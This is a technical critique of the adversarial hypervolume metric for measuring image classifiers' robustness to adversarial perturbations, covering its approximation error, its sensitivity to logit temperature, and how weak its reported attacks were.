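The hypervolume indicator normally measures what an optimizer has achieved, so a larger value is better for the optimizer. Here the optimizer is the attacker. With the reference point at the worst corner for the attacker, size 1 and margin 1, the five points in the example have a hypervolume of

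0.25 · (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.425

A stronger attack would increase this area.

Guo and colleagues put the reference point at (0, 0) instead, which is the best corner for the attacker. A rectangle from there to a point on the frontier contains combinations of small size and low margin that the attacker can't reach. The rectangles together cover

0.25 · (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.35

The model is more robust when this area is larger. The remaining 0.225 of the unit square belongs to neither area, because the frontier passes through it and the five points don't determine exactly where.

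Moving the reference point to the origin also allows a dominated point, which adds nothing to the usual indicator, to increase the area. Suppose the attack at size 0.75 finds a margin of 0.6 instead of 0.1. Its rectangle is 0.6 high and covers three quarters of the range, which raises the score from 0.35 to 0.50. The evaluator already knows that 0.6 is too high, because the attack reached 0.5 at size 0.5 and the same perturbation is allowed at 0.75. Carrying the lowest margin forward reduces the score to 0.45. Guo and colleagues don't include this step in their algorithm because they assume that PGD finds the lowest margin at every size.

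The origin is a natural reference point because zero has an obvious meaning for both perturbation size and margin. The evaluator's choice of maximum budget can still change which of two models scores higher, as the choice of upper limit can for the area under the robustness curve.

### The algorithm

For a maximum budget ε and N budgets, the computation for each test image is as follows:

1. Attack the image at budgets of ε/N, 2ε/N and so on up to ε, each time trying to minimize the confidence margin.
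2. Record the margin found at each budget, or zero if the model misclassifies the image.
3. Draw a rectangle of width 1/N for each budget, with the recorded margin as its height.
4. Add up the areas of the rectangles.

The score is the mean of these areas over the test images. (The published pseudocode passes the budget ε/N to the attack in every round, but the accompanying text describes the rising budgets listed here.)

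Each rectangle covers the interval to the left of its budget, so its height is the value at the right-hand end. For M images, with Fⱼ as the frontier of image j, this gives

AH = (1/M) · Σⱼ (1/N) · Σᵢ Fⱼ(iε/N), with i from 1 to N

The score is the average of N · M margins. It lies between 0 and 1, and an image that the model misclassifies without an attack adds nothing to it. The average excludes F(0), the margin on the unaltered image.

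In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used ten budgets and a 20-step version of Auto-PGD, so each image required 200 steps. Their maximum budgets were the ones on the RobustBench leaderboard. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the budgets were therefore 0.8, 1.6 and so on up to 8 levels. Two models that differ only in their resistance to larger changes get the same score.

The attack has to minimize the margin directly, because the image with the highest cross-entropy may not have the lowest margin. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.35 and 0.25, while a second gives them 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The second has the higher cross-entropy because the true class is less likely, but its margin is 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the first. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced Auto-PGD's usual loss with one based on the margin.

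### How far the rectangles are from the true area

As F never rises, rectangles with the right-hand height fit under the curve, and rectangles with the left-hand height cover it. For the example image, the two sums are:

| Rectangle height | Calculation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand value (AH) | 0.25 · (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) | 0.35 |
| Left-hand value | 0.25 · (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) | 0.575 |

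The true area lies between 0.35 and 0.575.

Guo and colleagues derive a limit on the error from the assumption that F is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its slope never exceeds some constant L₀. Before dividing by ε to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1, they get

error ≤ ε²L₀/N

A more careful calculation halves this limit. At a distance t to the left of a rectangle's right-hand end, F is at most L₀t above the rectangle. Integrating L₀t from t = 0 to ε/N gives an error of at most ε²L₀/(2N²) per rectangle, or ε²L₀/(2N) for all N rectangles together.

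The difficulty in either case is that no one knows L₀ for a trained network, and it can be very large. Monotonicity gives a limit without it. The true area can't exceed the left-hand sum, so the error is at most the difference between the two sums:

error ≤ (ε/N) · Σᵢ [ F((i−1)ε/N) − F(iε/N) ] = ε · [F(0) − F(ε)] / N

All the values between the first and the last cancel. In the example, the limit on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.9/4, or 0.225, which matches the gap in the table. This limit is never larger than the published one, because a curve with a slope of at most L₀ can't fall by more than εL₀ over the whole range.

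The difference matters most for undefended networks, whose margins can collapse under tiny changes. Suppose the margin falls evenly from 0.9 to zero over the first tenth of the perturbation range. With that range scaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope has magnitude 9. For N = 10, the published limit is then 0.9, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1, while the limit from monotonicity is 0.09.

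*Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and de Montbrun, 2023) describes the same argument in terms of boxes, each with two neighbouring measured points at opposite corners. The total area of the boxes is the limit on the error. As with the robustness curve, joining the points with straight lines halves this limit. In the example, straight lines give an area of 0.4625, which is at most 0.1125 from the true value. This improvement requires only one extra measurement, the margin on the unaltered image.

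The boxes also show where another attack would help most. Gaillard and colleagues study GreedyBox, an algorithm that always takes the next measurement in the middle of the largest box. In the example, the boxes have areas of 0.025, 0.075, 0.1 and 0.025, so the next attack should be at size 0.625. That attack halves the largest box's area whatever margin it finds between 0.1 and 0.5, which reduces the total from 0.225 to 0.175. Doubling N would reduce the total to 0.1125, but would take four more attacks.

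These limits do not cover the error from a weak attack. An attack that misses the lowest margin makes F too high, which raises the measured AH, while the right-hand rectangles lower it. The measured AH may therefore be above or below the true value, whereas a measured robustness curve is always an upper bound. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on AH can report the left-hand sum.

### What ten budgets mean for small differences

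With N = 10, the score on the 0-to-1 scale is too low by at most a tenth of the average fall in margin over the range. The error is usually about half that, because the right-hand sum for a smooth curve is too low by about [F(0) − F(ε)]/(2N). Individual frontiers may fall steeply, but at different perturbation sizes, so their average over thousands of images is fairly smooth.

Suppose model A's average margin falls from 0.7 to 0.3 between zero and the maximum budget, and model B's falls from 0.8 to 0.2:

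| | Fall in average margin | Largest possible error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Both scores are too low, so much of the error cancels when comparing the models. But B's score is typically underestimated by 0.01 more than A's, so a lead of 0.005 for A could be due entirely to the rectangle approximation. Three of the CIFAR-10 models that Guo and colleagues tested have ℓ∞ scores within 0.0015 of each other, which is too close to rank with this method unless their margins fall by almost the same amount. Joining the points with straight lines would remove most of this error.

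Guo and colleagues conclude that the error becomes negligible with more than ten budgets. They compared scores for smaller N with the score for N = 20, which they treated as the true value. This makes the error look smaller than it is. If the real error is c/N for some constant c, the score for N = 20 is off by c/20. The comparison then shows an error of c/10 − c/20 = c/20 at N = 10, which is half the real error of c/10, and no error at N = 20.

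L₀ was also chosen to make the theoretical curve match the measured errors. The match supports the claim that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it is weak evidence of how large the error would be for another model. The test used a single adversarially trained model in ℓ2 and measured confidence with normalized cross-entropy, not the margin used in the main experiments.

### The link to the area under the robustness curve

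An image counts as robust at budget z exactly when F(z) is positive. Replacing F with 1 wherever it is positive therefore turns AH into the area under the robustness curve, divided by ε. For the example image, the margins of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the score rises from 0.35 to 0.75.

The margin is never greater than 1, so AH can't exceed this area when both use the same budgets. They are equal only if the model gives the true class a probability of 1 whenever it is right. In general,

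AH = (area under the robustness curve / ε) · (average margin where the model is still right)

The second factor averages over every image-budget pair where the attack fails. For the example image, this average is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.467, and multiplying it by the first factor, 0.75, gives 0.35.

Either factor can determine which model ranks higher. A model with an average robust accuracy of 80% and an average margin of 0.5 has an AH of 0.40. A model with a lower average robust accuracy of 70% but a larger average margin of 0.7 has a higher AH of 0.49.

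Guo and colleagues argue that AH contains more information than robust accuracy. The frontiers do, because they show both the margin and the point where the model fails, but the final score doesn't. An AH of 0.40 could also come from a robust accuracy of 50% and a margin of 0.8, so the evaluator needs to report the area as well.

### Averages over perturbations at one budget

AH uses the worst perturbation at each budget and averages over budgets. Two earlier measures keep the budget fixed and consider many perturbations of that size.

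Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, start from an imaginary defence that eliminates 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. An attacker can still find one of the remaining 1%, so robust accuracy is zero, the same as without a defence. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, estimates how much freedom an attacker needs to find a harmful perturbation at a given budget:

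- In ℓ2, they pick a random direction and measure the angle between it and the nearest harmful perturbation of length ε. Sparsity is the average angle over many directions.
- In ℓ∞, they start from a perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every value by ε. They then let the attacker reverse these changes for a growing, randomly ordered set of values. Sparsity is the average number of values the attacker must control to cause an error.

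They find the required angle or number by binary search, running a restricted form of PGD at each step, and usually average over 100 random starting points per image. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, their ℓ∞ results at about 8/255 include:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Sparsity (values) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 56.8 |
| Ordinary training with JPEG compression of inputs | 0% | 80.9 |
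| Mądry's adversarial training | 47.19% | 277 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarial training | 65.83% | 202 |

Sparsity separates the first two models, which robust accuracy can't do. But sparsity is averaged only over images for which a harmful perturbation exists, so it is a poor basis for ranking the last two. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with the fewest harmful perturbations. These images then drop out of the average, and sparsity falls even though the model has improved.

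Guo and colleagues describe sparsity as the proportion of perturbations that are harmless, but the two can differ greatly. If every perturbation that raises one particular input value is harmful, half of the ℓ∞ starting points are already harmful and need no changes. For the other half, the attacker must control that value, which on average comes halfway through the random order, at about 3,072/2. The average over all starting points is therefore about 3,072/4, or 768. This model would have a much higher sparsity than any in the table, although half of the perturbations break it.

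Sparsity can also be plotted against the budget, as Olivier and Raj did for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. At large ℓ2 budgets, both networks had nearly zero robust accuracy, but the adversarially trained network's sparsity was over five times as high. Its curve also had a small peak at 0.5, the budget used in training. They think training had removed some harmful perturbations of length 0.5 but left shorter ones, which sparsity at 0.5 doesn't count. The same thing could happen to a frontier defined with perturbations of exactly size z.

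Probabilistic robustness, from Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, uses random perturbations instead of attacks. An image counts as robust if the model is right for at least a share 1 − τ of the perturbations within the budget:

ProbAcc(τ) = share of images for which P[ F(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − τ

In this formula, F(x + δ) is the predicted class, and δ is drawn at random from all perturbations within the budget. With τ = 0.01, the model may fail on up to 1% of them. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the results for three training methods were:

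| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The third method trains the network on the random perturbations that cause the highest losses. It gives the best protection against random changes but almost none against an attacker at this budget. A high ProbAcc is useful if the changes come from a source such as sensor noise rather than an attacker. AH doesn't reflect this benefit, because a single harmful perturbation brings F to zero, however rare it is.

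## What the adversarial hypervolume experiments show

The adversarial hypervolume (AH) averages a model's lowest confidence margin over a range of perturbation sizes, so it can distinguish between models that fail on the same number of images. Guo and colleagues tested it with 20-step attacks at ten perturbation sizes, on networks from RobustBench and others they trained themselves.

### Two models with the same robust accuracy

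The clearest support for AH comes from two versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small network with 18 layers, under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Robust accuracy | AH |
|---|---|---|
| First ResNet-18 | 76.28% | 0.7250 |
| Second ResNet-18 | 76.34% | 0.5889 |

These networks differ in robust accuracy by six images out of 10,000, too few to separate them, but their AH scores are far apart. Guo and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten random seeds and confirmed the difference with a rank-sum test, which sorts both models' scores together and checks whether one model's are consistently higher. For networks that are already trained, the seeds can only vary the attack, so the test rules out luck in the attack but doesn't show that retraining the networks would give the same gap.

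AH is the product of average robust accuracy over the budgets and the average confidence margin where the model is still right. The first network's AH is 23% higher. Both networks have a robust accuracy of about 76.3% at the largest budget, and their accuracy at smaller budgets can't exceed their clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 networks that Croce and colleagues list for ℓ2 have clean accuracies of at most 90.57%. If that also holds for these two, their average robust accuracies differ by at most 19%, and the rest of the gap in AH must come from confidence.

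The difference in AH between the two networks is real, but their confidence, meaning the probabilities they assign, probably explains nearly all of it. If both accuracy curves fall in a straight line from 90%, the average robust accuracy is about 82% for each network, while the average margins are 0.88 and 0.71.

### Adversarial hypervolume training

Guo and colleagues also propose a training method meant to improve robustness at every perturbation size. It combines four existing techniques:

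- TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that also rewards stable predictions.
- Adversarial weight perturbation, which also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights during training.
- A perturbation budget that rises as training proceeds, instead of staying fixed.
- Additional training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Only the rising budget is related to the adversarial frontier, because it exposes the network to attacks of many sizes. The training loss doesn't contain AH. For an image x with label y, TRADES minimizes

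L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and β sets its weight. A network can reduce this term by becoming less confident. With two classes, if an attack lowers the gap between their logits from 2 to 1, the divergence is 0.067. If the network halves all its logits, the gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the divergence is only 0.026, although the predicted classes are the same. The first term of the loss limits this effect because it falls as the network becomes more confident in the right class.

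To find out which parts of the method mattered, Guo and colleagues trained networks without the rising budget or without the synthetic images. An earlier version of their paper did this with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and measured confidence by normalized cross-entropy instead of the margin:

| Training | ℓ2 robust accuracy | ℓ2 AH | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ∞ AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.57% | 0.7642 | 63.62% | 0.6213 |
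| Fixed budget | 87.49% | 0.7563 | 62.53% | 0.6209 |
| No synthetic images | 85.22% | 0.7447 | 61.53% | 0.6377 |

The rising budget adds about one percentage point of robust accuracy in both norms but hardly changes AH in ℓ∞. The synthetic images improve everything except the ℓ∞ AH, which is highest without them.

The later version compares rising and fixed budgets for several training budgets, using ℓ∞ attacks and the margin:

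| Training budget | AH, rising budget | AH, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5444 | 0.5893 |
| 8/255 | 0.4656 | 0.4622 |
| 12/255 | 0.3431 | 0.3288 |
| 16/255 | 0.2319 | 0.1978 |

The rising budget is clearly worse at 4/255 and clearly better at 16/255, where it increases AH by 17%. This makes sense because adversarial training can fail if it uses large perturbations from the start, while at 4/255 there is less need to start with smaller ones.

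At 8/255 the advantage is only 0.0034. The scores of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the standard error of an average over 10,000 images is 0.0038. The error in the difference is probably smaller, since both networks were tested on the same images. However, the paper's ablation gives 0.4622 and 0.4556 for the same comparison, which differ from the values in the table by as much as the two training methods differ from each other. The claim that rising budgets significantly improve AH is therefore justified only for the larger budgets.

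### Less robust networks with higher scores

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, adversarial hypervolume (AH) sometimes ranks networks in the opposite order to robust accuracy, even when the gap in robust accuracy is large. The ResNet-18 that Guo and colleagues trained with their full method has a robust accuracy of 54.70% and an AH of 0.4622. A WideResNet-28-10 from Wang and colleagues has a higher robust accuracy of 72.35% but a lower AH of 0.4286.

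Removing the synthetic images makes the contrast even greater. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy falls from 54.70% to 40.84%, but its AH rises from 0.4622 to 0.5626, which would be a major improvement if judged by AH alone.

A rough calculation shows where the points come from. It assumes that robust accuracy falls in a straight line from clean accuracy, which is 92.44% for the WideResNet and, as a typical value, 87% for the two ResNet-18 networks.

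| Network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Estimated average over budgets | AH | Implied average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 72.35% | 81% | 0.4286 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, full method | 54.70% | 69% | 0.4622 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, no synthetic images | 40.84% | 62% | 0.5626 | 0.91 |

As robustness falls from one row to the next, confidence rises fast enough to reverse the ranking. Guo and colleagues attribute the last network's result to overconfidence and conclude that evaluators need both robust accuracy and AH.

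That is good advice, but it weakens the case for AH as a measure of robustness. If a score can rise by a fifth because a model has become overconfident, a higher score alone isn't evidence that the model is more robust. In the earlier version, Guo and colleagues suggest that low confidence across the range may be a sign of "enhanced robustness", although low confidence reduces AH.

The same version claims that synthetic images also increased AH for two networks from Rebuffi and colleagues. In ℓ∞, the network labelled as trained "with data" scored 0.7509 and the other scored 0.7113. But the higher-scoring network's clean accuracy, 92.23%, matches a RobustBench entry whose name indicates extra photographs, while the lower-scoring network matches the entry trained on images from a diffusion model. This comparison therefore doesn't support the claim about synthetic images, and the controlled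 experiments suggest the opposite in ℓ∞.

### Changing the score without changing a decision

Dividing all of a network's logits by a positive constant T, called the temperature, isolates the effect of confidence. This doesn't change any prediction on attacked or unaltered images, so the robustness curve and every minimal adversarial distance stay the same.

The probabilities do change. With two classes and a gap of m between the logit of the true class and the other logit, the softmax formula gives

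p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)) and p₂ = exp(−m/T) / (1 + exp(−m/T))

Subtracting the second from the first gives the confidence margin:

p₁ − p₂ = tanh(m / 2T)

For a logit gap of 1, the margin is:

| Temperature T | Confidence margin |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 |

Halving the softmax temperature T has the same effect as doubling all the logits. It raises the margin from 0.462 to 0.762 without making the network any harder to attack.

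With more than two classes, the effect has the same direction. If the true class y has the highest logit and j is its closest competitor, the margin is

p_y · [ 1 − exp( −(z_y − z_j)/T ) ]

Both factors rise as T falls, so every positive margin rises, while images the attacker can make the network misclassify still count as zero. As T approaches zero, all positive margins approach 1, and AH approaches the area under the robustness curve divided by the maximum budget. As T grows, AH approaches zero. A developer can give a network any AH between these two limits by choosing T.

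Even the same change to both models can reverse their ranking. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack at four equally spaced budgets leaves logit gaps of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 for model A. Model B has gaps of 6 and 4 at the first two budgets and is wrong at the last two. Their scores on this image are:

| Temperature, same for both | AH of A | AH of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
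| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Model A withstands every perturbation budget and model B withstands only the smaller half, but B scores higher at temperatures of 1 and 2. Requiring all models to use the same temperature doesn't solve the problem, because T = 1 has no special meaning for networks whose logits have different scales after training.

A small change would be enough for the WideResNet to overtake the full-method ResNet-18. If the WideResNet's average margin is 0.53, raising it to 0.57 would match the ResNet-18's AH. In the two-class formula, these margins correspond to logit gaps of about 1.17 and 1.29, so multiplying all logits by 1.1 would be enough if every image had the average margin. The actual factor depends on how the margins vary, but the WideResNet's AH would approach at least 0.72 as its logits grew, because its measured robust accuracy is at least that high at every budget.

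### When confidence matters

Rescaling the logits matters for systems that act on a prediction only if its probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a person. If the threshold is 80%, an attack that lowers the correct class's probability from 95% to 60% disrupts the system even though the prediction is still right. Dividing the logits by two would also change which cases the system accepts. A robustness measure that ignores the scale of the logits therefore omits something that affects how these systems behave.

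However, AH rewards confidence without penalizing confident mistakes, since every mistake counts as zero. Doubling the logits raises the margins of correct predictions and makes mistakes more confident, but only the first effect changes the score. A system that relies on a probability threshold could therefore become more dangerous while its AH improves. A more direct description of such a system would plot, against the budget, the shares of attacked images that the model gets right and wrong with a probability above the threshold.

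Calibrating every model before measuring AH might fix this. In a calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, the simplest calibration method, chooses the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a separate set of unaltered images. If a developer multiplies all logits by ten, the best T also becomes ten times larger, so the calibrated probabilities stay the same and rescaling gives no advantage. Calibration would probably raise the AH of many RobustBench models, since they tend to be underconfident.

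Calibration on unaltered images is a poor guide to confidence under attack. A calibrated model may still assign 90% probability to its predictions on attacked images when only half of them are right. Calibrating on attacked images would require choosing an attack and a budget, and averaging over budgets is supposed to avoid choosing one. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others.

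Another option is to replace the probabilities with a margin that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Huang and colleagues do this by dividing the logit margin by L, the largest drop in that margin within the perturbation budget, as estimated from the gradient.

Using this ratio in AH would create a score with different properties. For a linear classifier, an image at distance d from the boundary has a remaining margin proportional to d − z after the worst perturbation of size z. With a maximum budget ε, the ratio is (d − z)/ε, and its average over all sizes up to ε, counting negative values as zero, is

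d² / (2ε²) if d ≤ ε, and d/ε − 1/2 if d > ε

When ε is eight levels, distances of 4, 8 and 16 levels contribute 0.125, 0.5 and 1.5 to the score. Doubling the distance from 4 to 8 quadruples the contribution, so the score gives more weight to images that are hard to attack than the area under the robustness curve does. An image's contribution also has no upper limit. In AH, the probability margin can't exceed 1, which at least stops a few very robust images from dominating the result.

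Dividing by a gradient can also mislead when a network hides useful gradients, because L may be tiny and the ratio enormous even though another attack would succeed easily. Huang and colleagues exclude images with a zero gradient, but a leaderboard that did this would omit some of the images on which an attack is least reliable.

### Weak defences

Guo and colleagues hoped AH would help compare defences too weak to change robust accuracy much. They tested three methods that alter each image before an undefended network classifies it: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels; and spatial smoothing, which blurs small differences between neighbouring pixels. They conclude that only smoothing gives some resistance to ℓ2 attacks and that none of the three withstands ℓ∞ attacks.

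JPEG compression raised robust accuracy in ℓ2 but lowered adversarial hypervolume (AH). Confidence isn't necessarily the reason, because compression also reduced clean accuracy from 94.78% to 91.28%. The network was therefore probably less accurate at the smallest perturbation budgets and more accurate at the largest, and AH averages over both. Only the robustness curve and the margins can show how much accuracy and confidence each contributed.

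In the earlier version, which measured confidence by normalized cross-entropy, JPEG compression raised robust accuracy from 2.50% to 7.61% and AH from 0.0009 to 0.0521. The effect of compression on AH is therefore not consistent across versions.

The earlier figures for feature squeezing also reveal a problem with the attack. In ℓ∞, AH had a mean of 0.0394 and a standard deviation of 0.1945 across images. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation can't exceed

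√( μ(1 − μ) )

which is also 0.1945 here. A distribution reaches this maximum only if every score is either 0 or 1. So about 3.9% of the images must have kept almost full confidence up to the largest budget, and the network must have classified all of them correctly there. Yet the reported robust accuracy at that budget is only 1.61%. If both figures cover the same images and the same range, the attack used for AH missed errors that the attack used for robust accuracy found.

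Rounding colours to fewer levels makes gradient attacks fail, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded colour the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can circumvent these defences. If the attack used to measure adversarial hypervolume doesn't circumvent them, the result may reflect how well a defence obstructs that attack rather than how well it protects the network.

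### How strong the attack was

Since a weak attack inflates AH, it is worth comparing the robust accuracies that Guo and colleagues report with AutoAttack's results for the same networks on RobustBench. These are four ℓ∞ examples from the earlier version, matched by architecture and clean accuracy:

| Network | Robust accuracy, Guo and colleagues | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | AH |
|---|---|---|---|
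| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 72.35% | 67.31% | 0.7019 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.91% | 60.73% | 0.6809 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 64.23% | 55.54% | 0.7075 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 60.27% | 60.27% | 0.7502 |

The first three figures are five to nine percentage points too high. The last one and the same architecture's ℓ2 figure both match the leaderboard exactly, which suggests that Guo and colleagues copied them from there.

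That version ran only AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD components, with 50 steps. Guo and colleagues left out Square Attack because they thought it made little difference, but the large gaps show that their shortened test as a whole was considerably weaker than the full one.

The mixture of figures also created a false disagreement between the metrics. Sehwag's ResNet-18 has a higher reported robust accuracy than the WideResNet-34-10 but a lower AH. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet has both the higher robust accuracy and the higher AH.

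Correcting the accuracies doesn't remove all the disagreements. Nine adversarially trained networks from the earlier version have ℓ∞ entries on RobustBench. The rank correlation between their AH and the robust accuracy reported by Guo and colleagues is only 0.07. With AutoAttack's accuracies it rises to only 0.32, and Wang's network ranks first by robust accuracy but seventh by AH. Guo and colleagues describe the two measures as consistent overall. The measures are consistent in separating defended networks from the undefended one, whose AH is only 0.0912, but not in ranking these nine.

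The later version's comparison between the WideResNet and the ResNet-18 doesn't depend on the weak attack. AutoAttack lowers the WideResNet's robust accuracy to 67.31%, still more than twelve points above the ResNet-18's 54.70%, which a stronger attack could only lower. The two AH values are less certain, because nobody has measured how much a stronger attack would reduce each.

The ImageNet figures differ much more from those of other evaluations. For ℓ∞, RobustBench lists one ImageNet network from Wong and colleagues and one from Engstrom and colleagues. Both are ResNet-50s, as is the undefended network on the list.

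| Network | Guo and colleagues | AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues | AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 49.55% | 26.24% | 27.7% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 58.84% | 29.22% | 32.2% |
| Undefended | 26.98% | 0.00% | – |

The two AutoAttack columns use the same budget of 4/255 but different samples of images. The different samples can explain why these columns differ by one to three points, but not why they differ from the first column by more than 20. If the networks are the same, the attack of Guo and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Engstrom's network by less than four points from its clean accuracy of 62.56%, while AutoAttack lowered it by 33 points.

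A smaller attack budget could explain the high figures. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line up to 4/255, the figures for Wong's and Engstrom's networks correspond to budgets of about 0.8/255 and 0.5/255. The error in the published pseudocode keeps every attack at a tenth of the maximum budget, which would be 0.4/255 on ImageNet. A bug of this kind could have caused the high figures, although the CIFAR-10 results don't fit that explanation. The attack may instead have failed for another reason.

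Either way, the undefended network's 26.98% can't have come from a strong attack at 4/255, because AutoAttack reduces that network's accuracy to zero at that budget. The ImageNet results therefore can't show how AH behaves at the leaderboard's budget. Comparing robust accuracy under the AH attack and the full AutoAttack at the largest budget would have revealed the problem.

### A low score to beat

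On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the undefended network has an AH of 0.0611 with the margin as the confidence measure. A useless classifier that gives one class a probability of 1 for every image would score 0.10, so AH ranks it above a network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 has the same weakness, since the constant classifier gets 10% and the undefended network almost zero. But AH is meant to credit partial robustness, and the undefended network still gets too little credit to beat a classifier that ignores the image. The result also depends on the constant classifier's confidence. If it assigned 55% to its top class and 45% to the next, it would make the same predictions but score only 0.01.

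### Later work

AH doesn't appear to have become a standard measure, and no independent group seems to have published an evaluation of it. Scionis and colleagues, who also want to replace scores at a single budget, don't discuss it in their review of related work. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) applied multi-objective optimization to the attack itself by combining several loss functions, and found that this worked better than single-objective attacks. A stronger attack of this kind could lower the measured margins and so make AH more accurate, but AH would still depend on the scale of the logits.
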